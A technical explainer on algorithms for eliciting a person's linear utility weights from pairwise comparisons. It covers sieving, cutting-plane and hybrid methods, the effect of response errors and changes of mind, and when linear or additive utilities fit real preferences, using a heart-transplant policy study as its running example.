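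The rounds continue until no more than 2k candidates remain. The program then goes through these one at a time, always keeping the better of two.

An example with two attributes shows how step 4 can discard a profile the user has never seen. Without access, the cardiologist's weights of 0.6 on life-years and 0.25 on survival become 0.923 and 0.385 when scaled to length 1. There are six candidates, all of length 1.

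| Candidate | Life-years | Survival | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.923 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.994 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.969 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.862 |
| E | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.628 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.385 |

Suppose the sample is C, D and F. She prefers C to D and D to F, so C is the incumbent. The two answers mean that the differences

C − D = (0.2, −0.2) and D − F = (0.6, −0.2)

both have a utility of at least zero. Now take E, which was not in the sample:

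C − E = (0.52, −0.36) = 1.4 × (C − D) + 0.4 × (D − F)

The right-hand side adds positive multiples of two differences that she values at zero or more, so she must like C at least as much as E. The program discards E without a question, along with D and F. It has to keep A and B because both offer more life-years than C, and no positive combination of the two differences can have a negative first entry. Two more questions establish that B is the best of the remaining three. The total is four questions, compared with five for going through the whole list, a saving that is trivial with six candidates but not with millions.

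The envelope of the sorted order is the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of the differences between neighbours in that order. The algorithm can discard a candidate x if y − x lies in the envelope, where y is the incumbent. It tests this by solving a small linear program to search for suitable multipliers.

Zilberstein and colleagues enlarge the envelope by using the fact that no weight is negative. In the example, her preference for C over D is then enough to discard E:

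C − E = 1.8 × (C − D) + (0.16, 0)

The last term is a gain in life-years with no loss elsewhere, so it can't lower her utility. The researchers' program checks millions of six-attribute candidates in seconds.

### How large must the sample be?

A sample is large enough when its order makes most other comparisons redundant. In the order C, D, E, F, for example, comparing C with F adds nothing once the first three are sorted. C − F is (0.8, −0.4), which is 2.5 times D − E, so anyone who prefers D to E also prefers C to F.

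A sequence is conically independent if it has no such redundancy, meaning that the order of the profiles before a later one never determines how that one compares with the first. C, D, E is independent, but C, D, E, F is not. The conic dimension of a set of candidates is the length of its longest independent sequence. Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that if the conic dimension is k, there is always a list of at most k − 1 comparisons whose answers prove that a candidate is the best, though finding that list is a separate problem.

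Conic dimension adapts an idea from research on classification. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied programs that can ask a person either whether she liked a restaurant or which of two restaurants she liked more. They defined the inference dimension as the smallest number k such that, in any group of k examples, at least one example's label follows from the answers about the others. Conic dimension applies this idea to finding the best point under a linear score. It is defined on a sequence of examples, so each comparison only has to be new relative to the earlier ones.

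Either number can be large. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports a result by Kane and colleagues that the number of questions needed to reach an error rate p grows roughly with log(1/p) with two features, but can grow in proportion to 1/p with three or more. The paper avoids this problem by considering typical examples instead of the worst ones. For reasonably spread-out data, the chance that a random sample contains nothing to infer falls faster than exponentially as the sample grows. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses the same average-case measure to handle problems whose inference dimension is infinite.

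Sieving on a grid of profiles relies on a different remedy, which is to ignore tiny gains. The program also discards x if y − x is merely within a small distance η of the envelope, and an approximate conic dimension counts a comparison as new only if it falls at least η outside. Cohen-Addad and colleagues bound this number by a packing argument. An independent sequence with k steps between neighbours has 2ᵏ ways of adding up some of those steps, and no two of the sums can be closer than η. All of them lie in a ball of radius 2k, which only has room for so many. The approximate conic dimension is therefore at most the smallest k for which

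2ᵏ × (η/2)ᵈ > (2k + 1)ᵈ

This grows in proportion to d log(d/ε). Zilberstein and colleagues summarise it as d log(1/ε), which is of the same order when ε is smaller than 1/d, as it is in the heart study.

### Why half of the candidates go in each round

If k is at least the conic dimension, a round discards at least half of the candidates on average. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove this by ranking all N candidates from the user's favourite to her least favourite. The program doesn't know this ranking, but the proof uses it only for counting.

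We go down the line and add each candidate to the sample independently with probability 2k/N. We also keep a list of sampled candidates, adding one only if the order of those already on the list doesn't imply that the top sampled candidate beats it. The list is then a conically independent sequence, so it has at most k members.

Call a candidate open if its defeat doesn't yet follow from the list when the walk reaches it. Whether it is open depends only on earlier tosses. Its own toss therefore still has a 2k/N chance of success, and success puts it on the list. On average, then,

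length of list = (2k/N) × number of open candidates

The list has at most k members, so the average number of open candidates is at most N/2. The program can discard all the others. It may discard more, because it uses the order of the whole sample and not just of the profiles earlier in the line.

### From a near-best profile to accurate weights

The search can fall short of the ideal profile in two ways. First, her exact weight vector is probably not on the grid. The nearest grid point is at most ε/√2 away, so its utility is below the maximum by at most half the square of that distance, or ε²/4.

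The second is the tolerance in the discarding rule. Zilberstein and colleagues set η to ε²/4, so a discarded candidate can be better than the incumbent by at most ε²/4. This loss doesn't build up over the rounds because the incumbent goes into every new sample, which makes later incumbents at least as good as earlier ones. The last incumbent is therefore within ε²/4 of the best grid point.

The combined shortfall is at most ε²/2. It equals half the squared distance to her weights, so that distance is at most ε. For ε = 0.05, each individual shortfall is at most 0.000625.

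The number of questions follows from the size of the grid. The logarithm of the number of candidates grows as d log(1/ε), and so does the number of halvings. Each round sorts a sample of size proportional to k, which takes on the order of k log k comparisons, and k also grows as d log(1/ε). Multiplying the rounds by the cost of each gives an expected number of queries of at most the order of

d² log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε))

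This is an expectation because the samples are random. It grows roughly with the square of d, whereas the bound for binary search grows almost in proportion to d.

Unlike binary search, sieving works on any finite list of profiles, such as outcomes that clinicians consider realistic or the simulated results of actual policies. The user then compares only profiles from the list and is guaranteed to get a nearly best one, but the guarantee no longer covers the weights.

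### What a round costs

The heart study sets k to 0.5 × d × log(1/ε). With six attributes and ε = 0.05, k is 0.5 × 6 × 3.00, or about 9, so each round sorts about 18 profiles. Eighteen profiles have 18! possible orders, so any sorting method needs at least about 53 two-way questions on average to find the right one. Zilberstein and colleagues use mergesort, which needs at most 59.

Reducing 1.7 million candidates to 18 by halving takes 17 rounds, or about 900 questions. In the simulations below, sieving needed far fewer, somewhat over 100 at high accuracy. That is enough for only a few rounds, so each round must have removed much more than half of the candidates. But even one round takes more questions than binary search needs for the whole task, because most of them go to ordering profiles near the bottom of the sample, which the user would never choose.

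With the published constant of 0.5, there is also no proof that a round removes half the candidates. For η = 0.000625, the packing argument shows only that the approximate conic dimension is at most 118, well above 9. The true dimension may be much lower, but a program that took k = 118 would sort about 236 profiles in a round, which would take more than 1,500 questions. The program also tests for exact membership in the envelope, which is stricter than the rule in the proof, though the researchers found that it removed the same number of candidates.

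None of this affects the accuracy of the answer, because the program discards only candidates that the order rules out, whatever the sample size. Every round removes at least the sampled profiles below the top one, so the search must end, but it is uncertain how soon.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues also describe a cutting-plane method that doesn't use random samples. The program keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and takes its centre as a guess. It finds the candidate that would be best under that guess, along with a short list of comparisons that would prove it, and puts those comparisons to the user. If she agrees with all of them, the search ends. If she disagrees with one, her answer gives a cut that excludes the guess.

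This method has an advance bound because the list of candidates is finite. Although the single true weight vector has no volume, all the weight vectors that give the candidates the same ranking as it does form a region with positive volume, and no comparison between two candidates can cut into that region. The bound is much weaker than the one for sieving. When every attribute is either present or absent, it is about d⁵, compared with d² for sieving.

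### Starting from the cuts

Zilberstein and colleagues combine the two approaches more simply, in a hybrid algorithm that first asks up to T cutting-plane questions with ACCPM (T is 30 in the heart study). If the region of possible weights is small enough by then, the algorithm returns the region's analytic centre, scaled to length 1. Otherwise it lays out the grid and uses the candidate whose direction is closest to the centre's as the first incumbent.

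Before asking anything else, it prunes the grid. It removes every candidate x for which

max w·(x − y) ≤ 0

where y is the incumbent and the maximum is over all weight vectors still in the region. In other words, a candidate stays only if at least one remaining weight vector favours it over the incumbent.

The cardiologist's first three answers are enough to prune a large part of the grid. They left a region with four corners, and its centre scales to y = (0.889, 0.441, 0.125). The candidate (0, 1, 0) has the best possible survival and the worst possible life-years and access. A linear function reaches its maximum over the region at a corner, so the program only has to check four weight vectors. The one most favourable to this candidate is (0.407, 0.407, 0.186), where it scores 0.41 against 0.56 for y. The program therefore discards this candidate and those close to it.

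Pruning is safe if all her answers are correct, because her true weights then satisfy every cut and are still in the region. So when no vector in the region favours x over y, her own weights don't either. Changing from weights that sum to 1 to vectors of length 1 doesn't affect this argument.

If more than 2k candidates survive, sieving begins. After each sort, the program adds the new order to the existing cuts and repeats the pruning test on the smaller region. This test removes every candidate that an exact test of membership in the envelope would remove, because any weight vector consistent with the order gives a candidate in the envelope no higher utility than the incumbent. It also removes candidates that neither the old cuts nor the new order could exclude alone.

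The hybrid therefore removes at least as many candidates as sieving does, without extra questions, and the proof of accuracy still applies. The bound on its expected number of queries is the bound for sieving plus T, where T is at most 30. The bound is higher because the cutting-plane phase might produce a long thin region that prunes very little. The proof doesn't establish any improvement over sieving, so any gain has to be shown in experiments.

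Of two profiles of length 1, the better is always the one closer to the weights, so a candidate survives pruning only if it is closer to some possible weight vector than the incumbent is. If every remaining weight vector is within r of the incumbent, every surviving candidate is within 2r of it. On a grid of 1.7 million points, about 6,000 lie within 0.2 of a typical point and about 180 lie within 0.1, so reducing r from 0.1 to 0.05 removes about 97% of the remaining candidates.

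Thirty questions can reduce r greatly. If each cut halved the region, 30 cuts would leave less than a billionth of it, while each grid point accounts for a little under a millionth of the space. ACCPM's cuts are less even than that, but this roughly thousandfold difference leaves a wide margin.

### The simulation without errors

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the methods on simulated users who always answered correctly. Outcomes had six attributes, as in the heart study. At each level of accuracy, they tested every method on the same 20 random weight vectors, with a limit of 250 questions. They measured errors between vectors of length 1.

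Two of the methods served mainly for comparison. One used randomly chosen pairs as questions and updated the region of possible weights as ACCPM does. The other was a minimax regret method that Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields published in 2004, which the researchers ran over the whole sphere of profiles so that low regret would guarantee accurate weights.

| Method | Questions needed | Advance guarantee |
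|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Target not reached in 250 | None |
| Sieving alone | Over 100 at high accuracy | Yes, on average |
| ACCPM alone | Up to about 50 | None known |
| Minimax regret | More than the hybrid | None known |
| Binary search | Nearly the same as the hybrid | Yes, in every case |
| Hybrid | About 40 at ε = 0.05 | Yes, on average |

The choice of questions matters a great deal. Asking about random pairs failed to reach the target even with five times as many questions as ACCPM, although both methods used each answer in the same way.

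Adding cutting planes to sieving reduced the number of questions by more than half. Adding sieving to cutting planes saved much less, perhaps ten questions, and even that saving may owe little to sieving. A typical run of 40 questions uses 30 for cutting planes, and the remaining ten are far too few to sort 18 profiles. In most runs, pruning presumably left so few candidates that the program went straight to the final search. The hybrid can stop once those few candidates have been compared with each other, whereas ACCPM alone has to continue until its box around the region is small enough, which is a cautious test. If so, sieving is a fallback for the occasional run in which the cuts have stalled.

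This would be easy to check with two results that the paper does not report: how many simulated runs reached a full round of sieving, and how ACCPM performs with pruning and a final search but no sieving.

The simulation also used only 20 weight vectors. It tested only six attributes, so it can't show how the methods compare as attributes are added. Sieving's bound grows faster with the number of attributes than binary search's does, which could matter with 10 or 15. The researchers chose the hybrid's settings, including the 30 cutting-plane questions and the constant 0.5, after tuning them in simulation, whereas binary search has almost nothing to tune. They did not test the methods of Wei and Lobel and their colleagues, which also come with guarantees.

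With error-free answers, the hybrid only ties with binary search. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge this in their introduction, although they write in the abstract that the hybrid "outperforms prior techniques in practice". Binary search is simpler and has a much better worst-case guarantee, 35 questions. If answers were always correct, a designer would have little reason to choose the hybrid, except for ACCPM's better early estimates. Zilberstein and colleagues preferred it mainly because people make mistakes.

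## What happens when people answer inconsistently?

The cardiologist's second question offered more life-years in one option and more access in the other, and she preferred the first, by 0.661 to 0.631. Suppose that she is tired and clicks on the second one. The program then records the opposite cut:

w₃ ≥ 0.410w₁ + 0.046w₂

For her true weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the right-hand side is about 0.26, which is more than 0.15, so the program has excluded them. The nearest weight vector still in the region is about (0.54, 0.23, 0.23), which is 0.104 from her true weights, more than three times the permitted 0.029. Even if she answers every later question correctly, the estimate can never get closer than that.

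The program can't detect the mistake either. The boundary of each new question passes through the centre of the remaining region, so some weight vectors remain whichever answer she gives, and her answers never openly contradict each other. The region keeps shrinking around the wrong weights. Once it is small enough, the program wrongly certifies the estimate as accurate.

### Why the questions are close calls

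The questions that tell the program most are also the ones people are most likely to get wrong. In the cutting-plane phase, the two profiles differ by γd, where the separation γ is 0.3 and d is a direction of length 1 with d·c = 0 at the centre c. The utility gap between them under the true weights w* is therefore

γ d·w* = γ d·(w* − c)

The two options differ in utility by at most 0.3 times the distance from the centre to the true weights, so the questions get harder as the estimate improves. When the centre is 0.1 away, the difference is at most 0.03, and when it is 0.02 away, the difference is at most 0.006.

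Zilberstein and colleagues model mistakes with a noise tolerance δ. They assume that a respondent prefers the worse option only if the two utilities differ by at most δ, and says "too close to call" only within the same margin. Their simulated users follow a specific version of this rule, in which the program adds a random number between −δ and δ to the utility gap before the user answers. If the true gap is g, and g is less than δ, the chance of a wrong answer is

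(δ − g) / 2δ

For the cardiologist's first three questions, this gives the following chances.

| Question | Utility gap | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0% | 13% | 32% |

With δ at 0.1, she has about a 61% chance of making at least one mistake in three questions.

### Slack in every cut

The simplest remedy is the small slack in the heart study's cuts, which require only w·(x − y) ≥ −δ. If no mistake is larger than δ, the true weights satisfy every cut and remain in the region. The after-the-fact certificate therefore stays valid. (The cutting-plane phase has no advance guarantee to lose.)

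The tolerance δ limits accuracy. If a respondent makes no mistakes, any weight vector within δ/γ of hers also satisfies all the cuts, because moving that far changes the utility gap between two profiles by at most δ. With the heart study's settings, δ/γ is 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. The region can't become smaller than this, but the first phase is supposed to end early only when the diameter is at most 0.020, so someone who always chose the better option could not finish in that phase. At least one participant in the heart study did finish there, presumably because some answers were mistaken or "too close to call", which can make the region smaller. Doubling the separation between profiles would halve the 0.033, but it would also make the profiles more extreme.

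The cardiologist's mistaken answer was off by 0.030 in utility, so a slack of 0.01 would have been too small to allow for it. A slack of 0.03 would have been enough, but the program could not then have distinguished her weights from others up to 0.1 away.

### Bounded certificates in sieving

In the sieving phase, a tiny mistake can grow into a large one. Recall the two-attribute candidates C = (0.8, 0.6) and E = (0.28, 0.96), and add G = (0.79, 0.613), which is very close to C. Suppose a respondent's weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.28, 0.96), so that E is her ideal profile. She should prefer G to C, but only by 0.0098, and she picks C by mistake. Now

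C − E = 27.5 × (C − G) + (0.245, 0)

The program treats C − G as having a utility of at least zero, and the last term is a gain in life-years with no loss elsewhere, so it discards E. But E has a utility of 1 for her, while C has only 0.80. The coefficient of 27.5 turned a mistake of less than 0.01 into a loss of 0.20.

To prevent this, Zilberstein and colleagues limit the sum of the coefficients to a number B. Let y be the incumbent, x a candidate, and d₁, d₂, … the differences between neighbours in the sorted sample. The program discards x only if it can write

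y − x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + a + r

where the coefficients αᵢ are non-negative and sum to at most B, a has no negative entries, and the remainder r is no longer than a small envelope tolerance ε_env. If every answer is right to within δ, each difference dᵢ has a utility of at least −δ under the true weights u*. The term a can't have negative utility. The remainder has a utility of at least −ε_env, because u* has length 1. Adding these up gives

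y·u* − x·u* ≥ −Bδ − ε_env

A discarded profile can therefore be better than the incumbent by at most ε_env + Bδ. Mergesort directly compares every pair of neighbours in its final order, so the assumption about the dᵢ holds whenever each answer is right to within δ.

The version that people used had B = 4 and a slack of 0.01. With B = 4, the program could not use a coefficient of 27.5, so this test would keep E. The bound then allows a loss of about 0.04 per discard. That sounds small, but the loss is half the squared distance between the weights, so it corresponds to an error of

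√(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28

which is more than five times the target. Losses can also add up over several rounds, because a mistaken sort may replace the incumbent with a slightly worse profile. The proof covers only a single discard.

The bound on the number of questions is even less secure. With B limited, each sort rules out fewer candidates, and Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that their original bound "does not automatically apply". They suggest that a version of conic dimension restricted by B could lead to a new bound. Until someone proves one, the algorithm that people actually used has no guaranteed limit on how many questions it will need, although providing that guarantee was the reason for adding sieving to the cutting planes.

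The hybrid also uses the remaining weight vectors to prune candidates. In the published algorithm, this second test treats the sorted order as exact, so it would discard E whatever the value of B. The paper gives no noisy version of the test. If the program used it unchanged, limiting B did not protect E. Adding the slack δ to the cuts from sorting as well would keep the respondent's true weights in the region, and the program would then keep E because those weights favour it.

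### Allowing a few false answers

Slack protects against any number of small mistakes, while another approach also handles large ones if there are only a few. According to Wei and colleagues, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) attach a yes-or-no "flip" variable to past answers and let the program reverse a limited number of them, while choosing questions by much the same geometric criteria as the older polyhedral method.

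If at most K answers may be false, a weight vector is excluded only when it contradicts more than K answers. With K = 1, the cardiologist's slip on the second question does not exclude her true weights, because they contradict only that answer. But the possible weights no longer form one convex region. With 40 answers, of which up to two may be false, there are 821 ways to choose the false ones, each with its own region. The method therefore needs integer programming, which handles yes-or-no variables but can be slow.

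An advance guarantee is still possible under this assumption. If at most one answer is false, a designer could run binary search by asking every question twice, and a third time only when the first two answers differ. Two matching answers can't both be false, so the final estimate is as accurate as before, and the search takes at most 71 questions instead of 35. However, the designer has to know K beforehand, and someone who misjudges a close comparison may well misjudge it the same way again.

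### Treating answers as evidence

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over the weights and make each weight vector more or less probable after every answer, but never exclude one completely. The probabilistic polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues (2007) and the method of Sauré and Vielma (2019) are both Bayesian. Wei and colleagues explain that such methods choose questions to reduce the remaining uncertainty, measured by the volume of the region that probably contains the weights.

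A common assumption is that a person chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/σ))

where g is the utility gap in favour of x and σ measures how erratic the person is. Let σ be 0.03, and suppose that the analyst considers only two possibilities, the cardiologist's true weights and equal weights, and finds them equally likely. On the second question, a person with her true weights would choose the option with more access 27% of the time, and a person with equal weights 84% of the time. Her mistake therefore makes equal weights about three times as likely as the truth. If the program repeats the question and she answers correctly, the odds swing back to about three to two in favour of her true weights. A later answer can undo a mistake, which is impossible with hard cuts.

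Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, use the same kind of choice model without a prior. They estimate the curve that relates amounts of money to utility from choices between gambles. Their method finds the curve and the size of the response error that together make the observed choices most likely, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how error-prone the respondent is. They prove bounds on the estimation error for a finite number of choices, under certain conditions on the gambles. These results don't directly cover weights on several attributes, and the tests used a simulated decision maker.

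Both approaches replace certainty with probability. Bayesian estimates can converge to the truth as answers accumulate, but only in probability, and no fixed number of questions guarantees an error below ε. Zilberstein and colleagues also object that the results depend on the chosen prior and error model, and that the computation can be heavy. But their own guarantee depends on a stricter error model, and it fails if even one mistake exceeds δ.

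### The simulation with noise

Zilberstein and colleagues repeated their six-attribute simulation with noise of up to δ = 0.1, keeping the limit of 250 questions and fixing the target at ε = 0.05. With little noise, ACCPM and the hybrid stayed close to the true weights, and at δ = 0.1 their errors were still below 0.35. Binary search deteriorated most, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower than binary search's.

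An error of 0.35 between two vectors of length 1 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, compared with less than three degrees for the target of 0.05. With an error this large, the estimate of the cardiologist's weights could be (0.45, 0.42, 0.13) instead of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), which would put profile Y ahead of profile X by 0.08 although she prefers X. If true weight vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, someone who asked no questions and guessed equal weights would be off by a little under 0.6 on average. So under the heaviest noise, the hybrid is much better than guessing, but its weights are too inaccurate to decide between similar policies. If the 30% difference also holds at that noise level, binary search would have an error of up to 0.5, barely better than the guess.

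The paper doesn't investigate why binary search does badly when answers are inconsistent, but its design suggests an explanation. In the cardiologist's search for the weight of life-years, the third, fourth and fifth questions have utility gaps of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.006. With δ at 0.1, she gets them wrong 38%, 31% and 47% of the time. If she gets the third wrong, the search confines the weight to between 0.625 and 0.75, and the estimate is 0.641 if she answers correctly afterwards. Binary search never returns to this axis, and errors on the other axes add to the total error. The hybrid's questions mix several attributes, so later answers can partly compensate for an earlier mistake, and the slack helps with small mistakes. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since a version of binary search for noisy answers exists and Zilberstein and colleagues don't report testing it.

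### How often people reverse themselves

Chen and Liu cite evidence that people choose consistently between gambles about 75% to 85% of the time, which helps in judging whether this noise is realistic. For moral choices, the best evidence comes from kidney allocation.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues showed people the same pairs of patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants reversed their answers on controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. Answers tended to be less stable when participants found the decision difficult.

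These studies had fewer than 50 participants each. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as number of dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the participant's usual answer to that pair. The rate was lowest when one patient was better on seven of the eight features.

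The researchers also fitted a linear model to each participant's other answers. Reversals were more common when a pair lay close to the boundary where the model predicts a tie. People who considered more features or took longer to answer gave less stable answers.

The δ model therefore roughly fits how people make mistakes, because most mistakes happen near ties. But people occasionally reverse an easy pair, which no small δ allows for, and mistakes are too common to ignore. At error rates of 10% to 18%, a 40-question questionnaire would contain four to seven wrong answers. Even at 6%, only about one respondent in twelve would make no mistakes. The heart study's questions may be harder than the ones behind these rates, since its program deliberately looks for near ties. They also concern outcomes, and nobody seems to have measured how often people reverse comparisons of outcomes. A slack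 of 0.01 is probably too small, because more than a fifth of the answers to the heart study's validation questions contradicted the fitted weights by more than that, although errors in the weights may explain some of these.

### Slips and changes of mind

A reversal can also mean that a person has changed their mind. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two participants were asked for their reasons and then changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter. Another began to treat the patient's expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Because these people had thought of something new, it would be a mistake to treat the change as noise and average their earlier answers with their later ones.

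To look for such changes on a larger scale, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how far a participant's models agreed with one another. They then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their models. Both were relatively stable for 147 participants and relatively unstable for 153. Another 55 had relatively unstable answers but stable models, a pattern that random slips would produce. The remaining 49 had relatively stable answers but unstable models.

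Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more time passed since training. Slips at a constant rate would make predictions equally bad at any later date, so either these people's priorities drifted or they became more careless.

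Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they really thought, which would make their later answers the better guide. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that analysts need people's reasons as well.

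The right remedy depends on why the answers are inconsistent. Suppose that halfway through the questionnaire, the cardiologist comes to care more about disadvantaged patients, and her weights become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. Her answer to the second question was correct when she gave it, but it now excludes her new weights by about 0.03, which is more than a slack of 0.01 can cover. Bayesian updating with equal trust in all answers would settle somewhere between her old and new views. A designer who wants her present view should give recent answers more influence, but one who thinks she is just tired should give them less. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, question whether adaptive questionnaires suit moral preferences at all.

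The program could repeat a few early questions at the end to help distinguish slips from changes of mind. Slips should go in both directions and mostly affect close calls. If the reversals consistently favour one attribute, such as access, a change of mind is more likely, and the program could ask the respondent about it. The heart study reports no repeated questions.

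## When is a linear utility a fair description of what people want?

Sometimes no set of weights fits a person's answers, even though she made no mistakes and never changed her mind. Her preferences may not be linear. A program that assumes linearity will still return weights for her, and the optimiser will use them.

### Why the theory assumes linearity

Zilberstein and colleagues justify the assumption partly by the exponential bound mentioned earlier. That bound applies to finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people who can have any monotone utilities, meaning that improving an attribute never lowers utility.

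The proof shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also quickly find out whether two secret lists have an item in common, which is known to be slow. With six attributes, it works as follows:

1. There are 20 ways to choose three attributes out of six. For each one, take the profile with 0.577 on the three chosen attributes and 0 on the rest. All 20 profiles have length 1.
2. Two people each approve some of the 20 profiles and keep their lists secret. A person's utility is 1 for any profile that is at least as good on every attribute as one she approves, and 0 otherwise. This utility is monotone.
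3. A profile of length 1 can't improve on another in one attribute without being worse in a different one. Among profiles of length 1, only the approved ones therefore score 1.
4. The highest possible total is 2 if the lists share a profile, and at most 1 if they don't. Finding the best profile therefore reveals whether the lists overlap.

Computer scientists call this the set disjointness problem. The two people must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of possible items, even if they are allowed to get the answer wrong a third of the time. Here there are 20 possible items for six attributes, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty. A three-way answer carries at most 1.58 bits, so the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of items.

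The proof uses utilities in which lowering one attribute from 0.577 to 0.576 can make a profile worthless, and nobody feels that way about survival rates. The theorem rules out a method that works for every monotone utility, but it doesn't apply to the many models that are more flexible than a linear one without covering every monotone utility. It also matters little for the heart study, because 20 bits is only about 13 three-way answers.

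### When separate scores can be added up

Decision theorists worked out long ago which preferences an additive utility can represent. The standard treatments are Peter Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) and Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). For three or more attributes, Abdellaoui and Gonzales list these conditions:

- The person can compare any two outcomes, and her preferences are transitive: if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.
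- If two outcomes have the same level of some attribute, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that level is (coordinate independence).
- No attribute is infinitely more important than another (the Archimedean condition).
- Every attribute matters to her, and she can adjust each one finely enough to create ties.

With only two attributes, a further condition is necessary, which requires certain pairs of ties to imply a third.

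Coordinate independence is the condition most likely to fail. In the heart study, for example, the number of deaths that a higher survival rate prevents depends on the transplant rate, because the survival rate covers only patients without a transplant. If 40% of patients get a heart, raising the survival rate of the other 60% by ten points saves six lives per 100 patients. If 80% get a heart, the same increase saves only two. Someone who would give up one life-year per heart to prevent four deaths per 100 patients should therefore choose higher survival in the first case and the extra life-year in the second. Her choice changes with the transplant rate even though both options share the same rate in each case, so no additive utility fits her preferences.

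The study's questionnaire seems to have hidden this interaction. In the sample question, the first option has 3,857 transplants, at a rate of 77.1%, and 2,324 deaths, at a survival rate of 53.5%. Each count and its rate imply a list of about 5,000 patients, but the two counts add up to more than 6,000. By the study's definition, the survival rate should apply only to the roughly 1,150 patients without a transplant, which would give about 530 deaths. Participants who went by the death counts may have given survival more weight than they otherwise would.

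Equity can cause the same problem. Suppose a person counts each percentage point by which disadvantaged patients fall behind the overall transplant rate as a loss of 0.1 life-years per heart. She compares 12 life-years per heart and a 45% transplant rate for disadvantaged patients with 11 life-years and a 60% rate. If the overall rate for the same period is 45%, neither option leaves these patients behind, so she prefers the first. If it is 75%, the options are worth 12 − 3 = 9 and 11 − 1.5 = 9.5 life-years, so she prefers the second. A linear utility would fit if she also counted each point ahead as a gain of 0.1 life-years, because the gap is the difference between two attributes.

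Sometimes the solution is to define the attributes better. For example, replacing the survival rate with deaths per 100 listed patients would remove the first problem without adding any questions.

### From additive to linear

An additive utility can still curve. It is linear only if equal steps along an attribute are worth the same everywhere in its range.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe a procedure that can test this. An interviewer chooses a fixed step in one attribute, such as raising survival from 70% to 75%, and asks how many extra life-years would make up for losing it. For the cardiologist, 8 life-years with 75% survival is as good as 8.7 with 70%. Asked the same question starting from 8.7 years, she answers 9.4, and starting from 9.4, she answers 10.1. Her steps are all 0.7 years, so her utility for life-years is linear over this range. If the steps had grown longer, each additional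 year would have been worth less to her than the one before.

A linear utility is fairly plausible for survival, at least if every death matters equally to the person, because each percentage point represents the same number of deaths when the number of untransplanted patients is fixed. It is less plausible for access, because many people would probably consider it more urgent to raise a neglected group's transplant rate from 20% to 30% than from 70% to 80%.

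Uncertainty makes the requirements stricter. Nobody knows exactly what a policy will achieve next year, and a designer who maximises average utility is in effect choosing between gambles. Suppose one policy has an even chance of making survival and access both good or both bad, while another is certain to make exactly one of them good, with an even chance of which. Each attribute is good half the time under either policy, so an additive utility must rate the two policies equally. Someone who wants to avoid a year in which everything goes wrong will prefer the second. Abdellaoui and Gonzales handle this with an extra term that multiplies the two attributes:

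u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1, and the constants make u equal to 1 when both are 1. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.6, k is about −0.56. The first policy then has an average utility of 0.5 and the second 0.6. A negative k means the attributes can substitute for each other, and a positive k means each is worth more when the other is high. The heart study's questions covered only outcomes that were certain, so the answers contain no information about k.

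### A preference that no weights can fit

A hospital director cares about two attributes, life-years and access, and prefers the balanced profile (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With linear weights, the first preference requires

0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ > w₁, so w₂ > w₁

and the second requires w₁ > w₂. No weights satisfy both. The balanced profile is the average of the other two, and a linear utility always gives an average profile the average of the two scores, which can't be higher than both.

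The director's preferences are ordinary. She values an increase in an attribute more when there is little of it. Her preferences fit the additive utility √x₁ + √x₂, which gives the balanced profile 1.41 and the other two 1 each.

A questionnaire that only shows profiles of length 1 would not reveal this. The balanced profile of length 1 is (0.71, 0.71), and it also scores higher than both corners under equal linear weights, 0.71 against 0.5. With two attributes, the director answers every question about profiles of length 1 exactly as someone with equal linear weights would, because both like the balanced profile best and like other profiles less the further they are from it. The program would learn equal weights, and the answers to further questions of the same kind would all fit them.

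The mistake shows only when the weights are used to choose an outcome. Suppose the achievable outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of the two, and the program estimates the weights as 0.51 and 0.49. This estimate is well within the permitted error, but the optimiser picks (1, 0), one of the two outcomes the director likes least.

With three or more attributes, some profiles of length 1 do reveal the difference. Someone with equal linear weights prefers (0.71, 0.71, 0) to (0.95, 0.20, 0.24), while someone whose utility is the sum of three square roots prefers the second profile. But the program cannot record that the model is wrong, so it would treat the answer as evidence for different weights.

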